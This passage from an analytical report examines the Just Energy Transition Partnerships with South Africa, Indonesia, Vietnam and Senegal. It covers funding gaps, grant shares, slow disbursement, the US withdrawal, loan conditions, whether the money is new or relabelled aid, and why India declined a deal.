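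The plan would cost €9.53 billion between 2025 and 2030, nearly four times the partners' offer. The largest items are cleaner public transport and vehicles, at €3.4 billion, and access to electricity, at €3.3 billion. The programme for reaching the 40% target, which covers large solar plants, storage and the grid, would cost only €1.5 billion. According to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, the government hopes to raise €3.6 billion from private investors, which would still leave a gap of about €3.4 billion.

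### A late plan and a first battery

The investment plan was due in June 2024. Bassirou Diomaye Faye had succeeded Sall as president that April, and his government wrote a new national development strategy. The investment plan follows that strategy's goals, such as cheaper electricity, Senegalese ownership of power plants and limits on public debt. ENERCAP delivered a first version in February 2025 and a fifth in late May, and the government presented the plan in July, thirteen months late. It attracted so little notice abroad that Csanadi and Helmeci still counted it as unpublished in October.

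The first investment, in battery storage, began on 31 March 2026, almost three years after the declaration. Bärbel Kofler, parliamentary state secretary at Germany's development ministry, helped lay the cornerstone, according to Table.Media's *Energy transition* (2026). This is probably the battery planned for Diass, where Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, inaugurated a solar plant with Sall in 2022. The investment plan sets aside a €10 million concessional loan for the Diass battery, or 0.4% of the partners' offer.

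By the end of September 2025, only 8% of the €2.5 billion, or about €200 million, had been "effectively mobilised", according to *Transition énergétique au Sénégal* (Wagué, 2026), an article about a conference in Dakar on 1 and 2 December 2026. This is the most recent figure for the money as a whole. The first investment was still six months away, so the figure probably includes signed agreements or programmes that were already running, and actual payments may have been lower.

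Wagué attributes the delay partly to a shortage of projects ready for funding, the same problem the partners reported in South Africa. In August 2026 a Senegalese delegation went to Johannesburg to learn how South Africa prepares and tracks its projects.

### A state that cannot easily borrow

Faye's government discovered that its predecessor had left borrowing out of the official figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the missing debt at more than $11 billion and froze a $1.8 billion lending programme, according to a Reuters report, *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026). Senegal had signed the partnership before this came out, so the partners had offered mostly loans to a country without knowing how much it owed.

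Estimates of Senegal's debt at the end of 2024 range from 112% to 132% of GDP, mostly because the country has since revised its GDP figures upwards by about 20%. A debt of 132% of the old GDP is about 110% of the new one. The finance ministry uses the new figures in the Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF’s Good Offices* (2026), which puts the debt at 73% of GDP before the audit and 112% after it. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's figure of about 120% probably uses the old GDP and leaves out the debts of state-owned companies.

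If Senegal drew all €1.79 billion of the partnership's loans and the whole amount became public debt, the debt would rise by about 4.6% of GDP, far less than the 39 percentage points that the audit added to the recorded debt.

However, Senegal is now asking its creditors for relief. In October 2026, Moody's rating for Senegal was Caa2, a grade for very risky debt, according to *Senegal Debt Crisis and IMF Talks Explained* (Diarra, 2026). The government has applied to the G20's Common Framework, under which creditor governments renegotiate a poor country's debts together and expect private lenders to offer similar terms. *Senegal Debt Plan Avoids the Word Restructuring* (Ncube, 2026) reports that it also wants talks with bondholders over $5 billion. The prime minister says Senegal will only "reprofile" its debt, meaning it will seek more time to pay and different interest rates, according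 to *Senegal Chooses to Reprofile Debt Rather Than Restructure* (2026).

IMF staff agreed on a new $2.2 billion programme on 1 September, but the fund's board had not approved it by mid-November. Senegal first had to complete its budget framework, deal with the hidden debt and secure financing from its partners, according to *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (Ncube, 2026).

Governments behind the partnership that have already lent to Senegal may have to accept later repayment of those loans while their development banks consider new ones. As Senegal's credit worsens, a cheap loan becomes more valuable to it and riskier for the lender.

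Under ENERCAP, two of the three priority solar plants would belong to new Senegalese companies, which would borrow the money themselves. The plan describes this as easier on the national debt than having Senelec, the state electricity company, borrow. Each plant would cost about €216 million. Concessional loans would cover 95%, and the owners would put in €3.6 million, less than 2%.

The owners would have so little of their own money at stake that almost any loss would fall on the lenders, who would probably ask for a state guarantee or a firm promise that Senelec will buy the electricity. Either would leave the state exposed if the project failed. Senelec might also own part of the companies, and Senegal's public debt figures now include state-owned companies.

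### Grants, debt relief or cheap loans

The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation argues that more loans, even cheap ones, cannot produce a just transition in a country this indebted. It wants the partners to offer more grants and, better still, to support debt relief beyond the partnership. Senegal's national platform for climate justice, a network of civil society groups from all regions, also wants debt cancellation instead of new loans. The foundation adds that the poor terms on offer are one reason the government keeps looking for investment in oil and gas.

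It also argues that the money may not be additional, because the plan does not clearly separate the partnership from earlier development aid. The plan gives some support to this criticism, since about half of the concessional loans for the quick wins would go to a national rural electrification programme. Those loans could still be additional, but the plan does not include enough information to tell.

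The argument for the loans is that the renewable power they fund would replace expensive fuel. Senegal spends about 4% of GDP on energy subsidies. Since 2012 it has paid Senelec roughly €2.1 billion to keep electricity prices down, not much less than the partners' whole offer. Cheaper power would reduce this bill. The IMF programme also requires Senegal to cut energy subsidies.

Whether solar power saves money depends largely on the interest rate. ENERCAP estimates that 100 MW of solar panels cost about €110 million and last 25 years, and that the accompanying batteries cost about €80 million and last ten. The table shows the cost of equal yearly repayments over those lifetimes. It excludes running costs and assumes that the panels produce 20% of their maximum output on average.

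| | Loan at 2% | Loan at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, per year | €5.6m | €12.1m |
| Batteries, per year | €8.9m | €13.0m |
| Total, per year | €14.5m | €25.1m |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour | 8.3 cents | 14.3 cents |

Senegal's electricity cost about 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2022, when fuel was expensive. The solar plant would save almost nothing against that price if financed at 10% interest, but at 2% it would save roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than enough to justify the debt. ENERCAP adds that real construction costs could be well below its estimates. Wagué reports a similar result from the Dakar conference, with solar electricity costing nearly twice as much at the higher interest rate as at the lower one. Senegal could not borrow even at 10% on international markets, where investors now demand over 14 percentage points more than on safe government bonds.

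Exchange rates are also a smaller risk for Senegal than for Indonesia or Vietnam. Its currency, the CFA franc, has a fixed rate against the euro, so repayments on a euro loan will not rise in francs unless that rate changes.

This is a good reason to borrow for solar plants, but a weaker reason to borrow for much of the rest of the plan. Power lines to remote villages serve people who use little electricity and can pay little for it, so the lines rarely earn enough to repay a loan. Yet ENERCAP assigns rural electrification no grants and €901 million in concessional loans, more than the three solar plants combined.

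## Why so little of the headline sums has arrived as grants or cash

No single measure of progress covers all four partnerships, because the governments report different stages of funding. South African officials publish allocations, while Indonesian ministers usually quote approvals. The table gives the latest figure for each stage. An empty cell means no figure exists.

| | South Africa | Indonesia | Vietnam | Senegal |
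|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline sum at signing | $8.5bn (Nov 2021) | $20bn (Nov 2022) | $15.5bn (Dec 2022) | €2.5bn (June 2023) |
| Latest total on offer | Almost $14bn (May 2026) | $21.8bn (Feb 2026) | About $14.8bn (March 2025) | €2.5bn (July 2025) |
| Public part | Almost all | $11.4bn (Sept 2025) | About $7bn (March 2025) | At least 88% |
| Grants as a share of public money | About 4% | About 3% | About 4% | About 6% |
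| Allocated | $5.8bn (May 2026) | | | |
| Approved or signed | | $3.93bn (Aug 2026) | About $330m (March 2026) | About €200m (Sept 2025) |
| Disbursed | About $2bn (Nov 2024) | $1.2bn, doubtful (July 2025) | | |

The Vietnamese total is the 2023 offer minus the American pledge, assuming nobody replaced that pledge. Indonesia's $21.8 billion, which Petromindo reported, includes $400 million that Germany added in February 2026. Indonesian officials call their $3.93 billion "utilised", and the Senegalese figure is for money "mobilised", but both terms probably refer to money lenders have agreed to provide.

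The Indonesian figure for payments is doubtful. In July 2025 an official said the partners had disbursed $1.2 billion in cash and had another $5–6 billion on the way, according to Carbon Pulse's *Indonesia sees JETP cash, $5-6 bln more in pipeline* (2025). Five months earlier, a German Embassy Jakarta statement had put approved loans and equity at $1.1 billion and the pipeline at $4.8–5.5 billion. The figures are so similar that the official was probably describing approvals. That would leave South Africa's $2 billion as the only figure for payments. It is two years old and may include loans not yet paid out.

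### Grants and cheap loans

Csanadi and Helmeci estimated that grants make up about 4% of the South African package, 3% of the Indonesian and 4% of the Vietnamese. These percentages are correct only as shares of the public money. Karg and colleagues list $300 million in grants for Indonesia, which is 1.4% of the total when the private half is included, and $320 million for Vietnam, which is 2%.

The share of South Africa's package that comes as grants may have risen since its first plan. Karg and colleagues record another $383 million in grants, which would bring the share to between 7% and 8% of the $9.3 billion then on offer. Csanadi and Helmeci, using a later and larger total, put it at no more than 5%.

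By comparison, the Green Climate Fund gives 42% of its money as grants, but it serves the whole developing world. It provided $2.1 billion in 2023, of which about $0.9 billion would be grants at that share. The four partnerships promised $1.1 billion in grants to just four countries over three to five years.

The grant share also leaves out what a country saves by borrowing at below-market rates. Karg and colleagues describe two loans of €300 million each to South Africa, at interest rates of 3% and 3.6%, five to six percentage points below what the country would otherwise have paid. South Africa therefore saves €30–36 million a year, or €150–180 million over the five years before it starts repaying the principal. That is roughly half of all the grants it was first promised.

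However, foreign loans carry a currency risk. A dollar cost 14.9 rand in September 2021 and 18.2 rand in March 2025, so each dollar of debt became 22% more expensive to repay in rand. South Africa would have faced the same risk on a market loan in dollars, but not on one in rand.

Meridian, the advisory firm behind the original South African proposal, suggested that grants and concessional loans together should make up at least a third of the financing. The public money in all three packages meets that threshold, but Vietnam's share drops to 19% if the private half of its package is counted. Csanadi and Helmeci object mainly to the amount of grants and concessional loans on offer, which falls far short of what the host countries' plans require.

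Cheap loans also can't replace grants for work that earns no income, such as retraining miners or compensating the owner of a coal plant. Karg and colleagues report that the transition in Mpumalanga alone needs more than five times the grants first pledged to South Africa. Tiza Mafira, who directs Climate Policy Initiative's Indonesian office, told Energy Monitor that Indonesia's financing mix looked like "business-as-usual financing for developing countries".

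### How much of the need the money would cover

Csanadi and Helmeci calculated that the packages would cover 13% of South Africa's needs, 20% of Indonesia's and 33% of Vietnam's. International Rivers put Vietnam's share at 11% because it divided the same $15.5 billion by a larger estimate of need.

The higher percentage is a share of the estimated $46.1 billion in additional aid and foreign investment that Vietnam's energy sector requires. The lower one is a share of the $134.7 billion cost of Vietnam's whole power plan to 2030, much of which Vietnamese companies and banks would finance. The power plan also includes fossil fuel projects that the partnership would not support, and omits help for workers. Both percentages also depend on which money is counted.

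| Money counted | Share of $46.1bn | Share of $134.7bn |
|---|---|---|
| Full headline sum, $15.5bn | 34% | 12% |
| Public money in the 2023 plan, $8.1bn | 18% | 6% |
| Public money without the US, about $7bn | 15% | 5% |

The $46.1 billion is the better baseline for judging whether foreigners are providing their part. But the private money was never firmly committed, so 15% is a more realistic figure than 33%.

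Karg and colleagues found that the partners' public money would cover 9% of South Africa's investment plan and 12% of Indonesia's. The partners never meant to pay for everything and described the sums as a catalyst for other investment. But GIGA, a German research institute, noted that they had not explained in any detail why this should work.

### The American withdrawal

The United States withdrew from the partnerships with South Africa, Vietnam and Indonesia in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. South Africa lost just over $1 billion, mainly commercial loans from the US Development Finance Corporation, and Vietnam lost $1.05 billion. Indonesia lost $1 billion in loans from the same corporation and a $1 billion guarantee for World Bank lending.

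These pledges add up to about $4 billion, or 14% of the public money in the three investment plans. Csanadi and Helmeci put the American share at about 10%. Leaving out the guarantee would lower the 14% to 11%, so they may have counted the guarantee differently.

Most of what the hosts lost was expensive or hard to use. The clearest case is the American guarantee, which, according to Karg and colleagues, would have taken effect only once Indonesia had borrowed as much as the World Bank allows a single country, which it had never done. Britain set the same condition on its own $1 billion guarantee but later signed a letter of intent that made the money accessible, so the American guarantee might also have become usable.

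Vietnam did lose $50 million in grants, about 16% of all the grants it had been offered.

Germany did the most to fill the gap in South Africa. It raised its commitment by around half, to about $1.8 billion, by early 2025, and to $2.68 billion by May 2026. The World Bank and the African Development Bank also increased theirs. Csanadi and Helmeci found that Germany offered a larger share of its funding as grants and concessional loans than any other funder did, so replacing American money with German money probably improved South Africa's terms.

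In March 2025 an Indonesian official said the country would still receive the full $20 billion, S&P Global reported. Germany took over the American role as co-leader with Japan, and by September the remaining partners and private banks had raised the pledge to $21.4 billion, according to Yustika and Iyer. That was more than the 2022 headline sum but slightly less than the almost $21.6 billion listed in the 2023 plan, which included the American money. Even so, the remaining partners must have added about $1.8 billion in public finance to bring their share back to $11.4 billion.

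The $400 million that Germany added in February 2026 may not all be new money. One of the two projects it covers is the Saguling floating solar plant in West Java, which had already obtained $60 million from European lenders in April 2025.

Germany had commercial reasons to stay. Its development minister, Reem Alabali-Radovan, brought a business delegation to Jakarta in August 2026 and said she wanted to make it easier for German companies to enter the Indonesian market, according to Antara News' *Germany reaffirms support for Indonesia's energy transition* (2026). The remaining partners might struggle to fill another gap of this size, because European governments are spending more on defence and reconsidering their aid budgets.

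The withdrawal also affected funds that support the partnerships indirectly. In 2022 the Biden administration directed a $950 million loan to the Climate Investment Funds, which finance coal closures in South Africa and Indonesia. The Trump administration proposed cancelling a $275 million contribution to these funds and the Global Environment Facility, another multilateral fund. Neither amount appears in the American pledges to individual host countries.

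### The private half

In Indonesia and Vietnam, the troubles of GFANZ put more money at risk. This private finance alliance was supposed to provide $17.75 billion. Its banking arm, the Net Zero Banking Alliance, set climate standards for its members' lending. According to Csanadi and Helmeci, several leading institutions left the banking arm after Trump's return because they feared reprisals from the US Department of Justice. Csanadi and Helmeci called it "an open question at best" whether the promised investment would still arrive.

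The hosts may have lost less than $17.75 billion, because the banks had never firmly promised that amount. A presentation published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, described GFANZ's commitments as "uncosted and unclear" beyond bringing financiers together and a general promise to match public money. A bank that leaves a climate alliance can still lend to a profitable solar farm, and members were never obliged to finance projects that would lose money. But the hosts did lose some of the coordination among banks, and the banks came under less public pressure to deliver.

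The Saguling plant shows how far private finance was from the amount expected. The Star's *Indonesia secures US$60mil for solar project* (2025) reported that Standard Chartered, a GFANZ member, and the German and French development finance institutions DEG and Proparco would invest a combined $60 million in the plant. This was the partnership's first financing deal for a specific project after the American withdrawal. Even if all of it counted as private money, it would be 0.6% of the $10 billion expected from the banks. Indonesia's $21.4 billion total still includes the full $10 billion.

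Public and private lenders may also be waiting for each other. The banks agreed to act once public money had arrived. But according to Karg and colleagues, at least $4 billion of the public offer to Vietnam depends on private developers proposing projects that meet the lenders' standards. Similar provisions apply to more than $1 billion each for South Africa and Indonesia.

Freddie Daley and Charlie Lawrie, who interviewed people involved in all four partnerships, blame derisking, in which public lenders take on some of a project's risk so that private investors will join. They argue that projects then compete on profitability instead of public need, so investors pass over important infrastructure. Defenders reply that public budgets are too small to pay for the transition alone, and the cost estimates support this.

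### Why payment has been slow

Neil Cole, the financing manager at South Africa's project management unit, blames a lack of investment-ready projects. "We don't have a shortage of capital in South Africa," he told Molelekwa. A lender needs a site, a design, permits, a cost estimate and a borrower who can repay, and many towns in the coal region have none of these. Cole's unit is introducing a service to help communities prepare proposals.

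The South African allocations fit his explanation, since policy loans moved much faster than money tied to particular projects or purchases. But readiness alone does not ensure quick funding. The first loan agreements for Vietnam's Bac Ai storage plant took over two years, even though the plant was already under construction and had loans reserved for it.

Indonesia has also had projects waiting. Its loans under negotiation were worth $4.8–5.5 billion in both February 2025 and January 2026. Many of the same loans were probably still waiting, though new proposals may have replaced approved ones.

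Few projects have been prepared, partly because grants, which normally pay for feasibility studies, are scarce. Nikita Sud, who studies the politics of development at Oxford, found that even these studies didn't guarantee money for construction. *The world's largest climate finance deal was built to flounder* (Sud, 2026) reports that 19 programmes worth $144.6 million had started or were nearly agreed in Indonesia by mid-2024. Early American, German and Canadian funding reportedly went to consultants for studies and technical advice. Sud also cites a news report from October 2024 that the pledges had not yet led to any new clean energy project or early coal closure in Indonesia.

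The lenders are responsible for some of the delay. Indonesia's money is split into more than 50 funding packages, ranging from $700,000 to almost $2 billion, and officials have to negotiate each one separately. Vietnam's money is split into more than 40. Even a small grant can therefore require its own contract, reporting rules and meetings.

South Africa's grants were paid out first, but very little of the low-interest lending for its coal closures has been paid out, because the borrower no longer wanted to go ahead with them. This suggests that high interest rates were not the main obstacle.

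Low electricity prices in the host countries are a more persistent problem. Governments hold them down for households and industry, so a new solar plant may not earn enough to repay even a fairly cheap loan. According to Karg and colleagues, Indonesia spent $6.15 billion on coal and electricity subsidies in 2023, more than half of the partners' public pledge. Vietnam spent $3.37 billion and South Africa $1.32 billion.

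Poor forecasts add to the problem in Indonesia. RMI found that planning data overstated demand for electricity and put capacity in the wrong places. These errors worsen the surplus of coal power that already discourages the state power company from buying more electricity. Indonesia's legal basis for closing coal plants early is also weak, and Yustika and Iyer warn that it may not survive a court challenge.

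Germany lends in both South Africa and Indonesia, which helps to separate these explanations. It has allocated all its money in South Africa but had approved only about a fifth of its Indonesian loans by January 2026, a difference that a slow German bureaucracy can't explain.

In South Africa and Indonesia, German money moved mainly through loans that paid for reforms or agreed results. These loans did not have to wait for a particular project to obtain a site, a design and a buyer for its electricity. Project preparation and national electricity rules are therefore the most likely main causes of delay in both countries, with the lenders' many separate procedures making it worse. In Vietnam, the state's rules on foreign borrowing were a larger obstacle, since they held up even a project that was already being built.

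Inflated headline sums make the percentages look worse but don't slow any payment. Indonesia's $3.93 billion is 18% of the total on offer but 34% of the partners' public pledge. The totals were vague from the signing, when the partners didn't say how much would be loans. Vietnam first received a breakdown of its public money three months later, and the partners revised it three times in 2023.

### How long loans normally take

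Lenders pay out construction loans over several years, so low payouts after three or four years may be normal. Csanadi and Helmeci note that many analysts urged patience because reforming an energy system is slow anywhere.

A hypothetical schedule can show how much delay is reasonable. Suppose lenders approve the public money evenly over five years, the longest period the declarations allowed, and each loan pays out evenly over the four years after its approval. After three years, lenders would have approved 60% of the money but paid out only 23%.

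| | Time since signing | Approved on this schedule | Paid on this schedule | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 3 years | 60% | 23% | 22% spent |
| Indonesia | 3¾ years | 75% | 35% | 34% approved |
| Vietnam | 3¼ years | 65% | 26% | 5% signed |
| Senegal | 2¼ years | 45% | 13% | 8% mobilised |

South Africa's spending in late 2024 roughly matched this schedule, although policy loans, which pay out faster than construction loans, make the result look better. The defence is much weaker for Indonesia, where lenders had approved less than half the amount the schedule implies. In Vietnam, signed loans were less than a tenth of the expected amount. Slow construction can delay payments, but lenders approve loans before most construction takes place.

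The governments themselves chose periods of three to five years, and their 2030 targets require new power plants and grid lines to be working by then. All the partnerships would look closer to schedule over a longer period. Indonesia, for example, would be close to schedule if the period for approvals were ten years instead of five.

### New money or relabelled aid

Nobody can observe what the hosts would have received without the partnerships, so the simplest check on additionality is whether a funder had approved the money before the signing. In Indonesia, at least three sums appear to fail it:

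- **Jakarta's north–south metro line:** Lenders earmarked $764.5 million in 2022, The Jakarta Post reported.
- **Coal closures:** The Climate Investment Funds approved $500 million in principle in October 2022, a month before the declaration.
- **An older Canadian fund:** Indonesia could draw up to $47.5 million from a climate facility that Canada had already set up at the World Bank.

Together they come to $1.3 billion, or about 11% of the public money in Indonesia's 2023 plan. The share would be somewhat lower if part of the metro money came after the signing or was not in that plan. Adding roughly $1 billion for the metro's east–west line, which Indonesia already intended to build, would raise the share to about 20%.

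Relabelling looks much worse as a share of approvals. The two metro lines made up 62% of the $2.85 billion that lenders had approved by September 2025. They may also explain most of that year's apparent progress. Approvals of loans and equity were about $1.1 billion in February, and the difference of about $1.75 billion is almost exactly the value of the two metro loans.

An early date doesn't prove that money was relabelled, however. Negotiations on Indonesia's partnership were well under way by October 2022, so the Climate Investment Funds may have approved their $500 million partly because they expected a deal. Daley and Lawrie point out that lenders agreed many of Indonesia's packages before Indonesia published its investment plan. But the plan came out a year after the signing, so those packages could still have been new money for the partnership, even if Indonesia had little say in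 choosing them.

Other partnerships also include older money. A World Bank list (2026) shows $47.5 million from the Canadian facility for Eskom's transition project in South Africa and $47.8 million for an Indonesian electrification programme. Karg and colleagues still judged a "substantial part" of the public finance across the partnerships to be new, though they did not estimate a percentage.

Even a loan that is new to Indonesia might have come from another developing country's share of a fixed aid budget. Leo Roberts of the think tank E3G said in Eco-Business' *Can ‘just transition partnerships’ usher in the end of coal?* that people had assumed rich countries would find new money "down the back of the sofa", but that those countries had not found any. To check this, an auditor could compare each partner's aid to the host country, and to all developing countries, before and after the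 signing. But each government defines climate finance for itself, so the partners' totals may not be comparable.

Germany's higher pledges after the American withdrawal are some of the better evidence that donors added new money, because Germany could not have planned its earlier aid around such a sudden gap. But it was already raising its South African commitment before the withdrawal, and it may have moved some of the money from other programmes.

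It is hardest to tell whether a project would have gone ahead without the money. That requires a record of what the host country was already planning and building. According to the UK government, South Africa's project unit was still establishing such baselines for its monitoring system in late 2025, four years after the declaration.

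## Disputes over conditions, and why India did not sign

Host governments have objected to the conditions attached to the money as well as to how slowly it arrives. Some conditions require a host to act before a lender pays, and others restrict what the money can buy.

### Five kinds of condition

| Kind of condition | Example | If the host does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Climate target | Indonesia agreed to keep power-sector emissions at or below 290 million tonnes in 2030 | Nothing automatic, because the declaration is not binding |
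| Coal closure | The Climate Investment Funds reserved $2.6bn for moving South Africa off coal | The fund can hold the money back |
| Electricity-market reform | Germany and the World Bank made policy loans to South Africa in support of a competitive market | The lenders can refuse the next loan |
| Chosen project | Lenders reserved about €600m for Vietnam's Bac Ai storage plant | Vietnam has to renegotiate before spending it elsewhere |
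| Purchases from the lender's firms | Spain offered South Africa $1.89bn in export credits | Without orders for Spanish goods, there is no credit |

The climate targets got the most attention when the governments signed, but they are the hardest conditions to enforce. The partners also set them before either side knew much about the deal. Karg and colleagues found that Indonesia signed without knowing the terms of the loans, and the size of the grants remained unclear for more than six months. The partners also knew little about whether Indonesia could meet its target. One person involved in the process told the researchers that the governments had agreed on it with "no credible and implementable plan".

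Market reform has caused the most argument inside host countries. State electricity companies often sell power below cost, which helps poor households but leaves little money for investment. Karg and colleagues argue that the partnerships lead hosts to give up some control over their electricity sectors and could make power less affordable.

Daley and Lawrie, in *Why the world’s most ambitious coal phase-out deal has failed*, describe pressure on Indonesia to break up PLN, its state power company, and sell its assets. One of their interviewees said the state would "pay twice", once to close coal plants and again to buy electricity from the private companies that replaced them. Daley and Lawrie attribute the pressure to the partnership's general reliance on private investors and do not identify a loan that requires a break-up, so South Africa's policy loans are a clearer example of this kind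 of condition. Lenders also have a practical reason to want reform in Indonesia, where a solar developer has almost no buyer except PLN.

Spain's export credits are the clearest case of money that must be spent with the lender's own companies. Csanadi and Helmeci also mention "localization provisions", which vary by funder and usually govern where goods or work must come from.

Individual loans have their own financial conditions. Before the United States withdrew, its $1 billion loan offers to South Africa and Indonesia each came with a 30% limit on equity shareholdings, according to Karg and colleagues. Many other loans require a guarantee from the host government. Indonesia may have to set aside as much as $8.4 billion for such guarantees, equal to almost three-quarters of the public money in its 2023 plan. It would lose this money only if borrowers defaulted.

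### Where the 55% figure comes from

In *Financing the JETP*, an analysis for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, Hauber (2023) wrote that 55% of Indonesia's funds had "strings attached" and almost 20% of Vietnam's were "earmarked for specific projects". Csanadi and Helmeci report similar figures, for which Hauber appears to be the earliest source.

Money can have strings attached without being earmarked. A loan for one named power line is earmarked, but a government that receives a loan in return for changing its electricity rules can spend the money on anything in its budget. Jain and Bustami, who cite Hauber, conflated the two when they described 55% of Indonesia's money as earmarked for specific projects. Csanadi and Helmeci's looser wording is closer to Hauber's.

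Hauber also found that more than 55% of the public money for Indonesia would be policy loans or ordinary loans to the state and its companies. If this is the same 55%, the share tied to named projects must be smaller, because policy loans are not tied to projects.

The Vietnamese figure has a different problem. Hauber put commercial loans at more than $10 billion, or about 70% of the partners' funds for Vietnam. That percentage is correct only if the funds include the private half of the package. The earmarked 20% could therefore mean about $3 billion of the whole package or about $1.6 billion of the public money.

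According to Hauber, the partners had chosen most of the earmarked projects long before the hosts published their investment plans, and had discussed some of them before the partnerships existed. Indonesia's plan listed about 400 projects, few of which had been part of the negotiations. Indonesia would have to reopen agreements it had already made to fund its own priorities.

Some money was also tied to a particular intermediary. Britain's offers to Indonesia and Vietnam each included $200 million through the Private Infrastructure Development Group, an investment body funded by several donors. The group's development company, InfraCo Asia, has to find and prepare the projects, and if it finds none, the host country gets nothing from that part of the offer.

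Earmarking lets a lender's parliament see what the money bought and prevents the host from diverting it to something the lender opposes. It can also help the host by reserving money for a large project that would otherwise lose out to quicker ones. But the host may spend scarce cheap loans on the lender's preferred project while its own first choice goes unfunded.

### Negotiating with many lenders

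Indonesia has more than 50 funding packages and Vietnam more than 40, each with its own eligibility tests and rules for running a project. The host country may need one set of environmental studies for a French loan and another for a German one, and may then have to report to each lender separately for years. Hauber describes officials spending "countless hours" trying to settle the details.

Much of this work takes about as long for a small package as for a large one. Suppose each package takes 200 working days of officials' time. Fifty packages would take 10,000 days, or about 45 people working for a year. If the partners combined the money into ten packages, about nine people could do the work in a year. The officials who understand foreign loans are often the ones a ministry also needs to prepare projects and write electricity rules.

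Having many lenders also makes it harder to find out who is responsible for a delay. Interviewees told Karg and colleagues that it was often unclear whom to contact about a problem or which partner could best meet a particular need.

Jochen Flasbarth, state secretary at Germany's development ministry, argued instead that the partnerships improve coordination. In Clean Energy Wire's *India, donor countries give up on Just Energy Transition Partnership*, he said donors no longer "knock on the recipient's door every few days" with slightly different approaches. That may be true of the broad political goals, which each group of partners negotiates together, but it is much less true of the loans.

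Jain and Bustami recommend paying out all the partners' contributions from a single facility. Hauber recommends fewer, larger packages and letting the host country allocate more of the money. Either change would save officials time but require each partner to give up some control over its taxpayers' money.

### Compensation or investment

The argument over conditions reflects a disagreement about why the rich states are paying. If the money is compensation for past emissions, the rich states owe it to the host countries and have little right to decide how the hosts spend it. It should also come mainly as grants, because the hosts would have to pay back a loan. If the money is an investment in cutting emissions, loans and conditions are normal, and the rich states can reasonably ask what each dollar achieves.

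South Africa made the case for compensation most openly. Its investment plan says that "those historically responsible for the problem" should bear the costs of adjustment. President Ramaphosa opened the later implementation plan by calling on the world's "historic and continuing polluters" to meet their financial commitments. South African trade unions had for years defined a just transition partly as one in which industrialised countries pay for the damage they have caused.

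The partners' choice of finance fits the investment view. According to Karg and colleagues, South Africa's Presidency expected most of the money to be grants and any loans to be on easy terms. The partners offered mostly loans, which led to distrust on both sides. Indonesia and Vietnam put less emphasis on redress, but Indonesia's plan still begins its account of the path to lower emissions by comparing the country's emissions per person with those of other large economies and showing what advanced economies have emitted since 1850. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that the Indonesian minister Luhut Pandjaitan saw the offers as "adding significant financial burden" to the state.

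Hosts also object that the partners still burn a lot of fossil fuel. Csanadi and Helmeci report that fossil fuels made up 93% of South Africa's total energy supply in 2022, compared with 87% of Japan's, 83% of the Netherlands' and 81% of the United States'. Canada, the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan each emitted more per person than any host country. SAnews reported in *Developed nations backtracking on climate change mitigation commitments* (2022) that ministers from Brazil, South Africa, India and China had that November accused developed countries of "double standards" for using more fossil fuels while pressing others to give them up.

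This objection is strong on grounds of fairness but weaker as an argument against accepting the money, because closing an old coal station can benefit South Africa whatever Japan does. Still, it makes the deal harder to defend at home, especially when the public loses a power station in exchange for a cheaper loan.

In mid-2023 Gwede Mantashe, South Africa's minister for mineral resources, called the just energy transition a foreign concept. He said the country "cannot work on the basis of a program developed in the Developed North", according to Csanadi and Helmeci. They argue that the idea was South African, because it grew out of Meridian's 2018 proposal and the unions' older campaign for a just transition.

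The reply is right about where the deal began, though foreign ideas and research also shaped it. The phrase "just transition" came from North American labour movements, and research by American think tanks around 2020 helped persuade the partner governments that closing coal plants early could be cheap. Mantashe's complaint also had some force if he meant the deal as signed, because the partners decided how much to lend and on what terms, and their agencies wrote the loan rules. One interviewee told Karg and colleagues that opponents of privatisation saw the coal closures as "effectively neo-colonial intervention" in a publicly owned energy system.

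### Why the talks with India failed

India was the largest country the partners approached. According to CSIS's *The G7 and Indian Just Energy Transition Partnership Roadmap*, the G7 declared in 2022 that it would launch partnerships with India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal. Germany and the United States led the talks.

On 9 November 2022, six days before Indonesia's declaration, India's coal minister, Pralhad Joshi, told a parliamentary committee that "no transition away from coal is happening in foreseeable future in India". The Ministry of Coal's *Parliamentary Consultative Committee of Coal Ministry Discusses Emerging Issue of Coal Mine* (2022) records his reasons. Coal supplied more than 51% of India's primary energy and about 73% of its electricity. It was affordable, demand had not yet peaked, and Joshi expected it to remain important beyond 2040.

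The ministry did accept a narrower kind of just transition. Officials told the committee that coal companies should look after workers and reuse land when mines closed in the normal course of business. The partners, however, wanted to pay for closures that would not otherwise happen.

The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, set out a broader principle at that month's UN climate conference. In *COP27*, he recalls telling ministers that a just transition "cannot mean de-carbonization for all countries". For India it meant lower-carbon development at a pace that protected food and energy security, growth and jobs, and any partnership with developed countries had to be based on that understanding.

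In private, the talks had barely begun. Jai (2022) reported in *India-G7 JETP stuck over coal, Centre's insistence on own transition plan* that American and German negotiators had been waiting since May for an official answer to their first proposals. The two sides had not decided on a sum or the outline of a deal. The United States wanted the deal to include closing coal plants, while India wanted money for renewables, technology and green jobs. "We aren't a poor country," a senior Indian negotiator said, adding that India's green energy companies could already raise money abroad. Another official cited South Africa's loan-heavy deal as an example of rich countries pushing their agenda on dependent ones.

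The government repeated its refusal in both houses of parliament. In December 2022 Joshi told the lower house that India had no plans for a just transition policy, and days later the power minister told officials not to retire any more coal-fired units for now, according to CarbonCopy, a climate news site. A year later Joshi gave the upper house the same answer on coal, according to Rediff's *India's Coal Reliance to Continue*.

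In 2023 Santosh Agarwal of the coal ministry predicted that coal demand would rise by about 40% by 2030 and peak only in 2040. She said India would open "mega-mines" and would not close any mines because of a just transition, according to Climate Home News' *Why India is rebuffing a coal-to-clean deal with rich nations*. On that forecast, miners would keep their jobs, so India did not need a fund to retrain them. In Context's *India wants a clean energy transition deal*, Gauri Singh of the International Renewable Energy Agency pointed to demand from households. Many families with new electricity connections were buying refrigerators and washing machines, and needed cheap power to run them.

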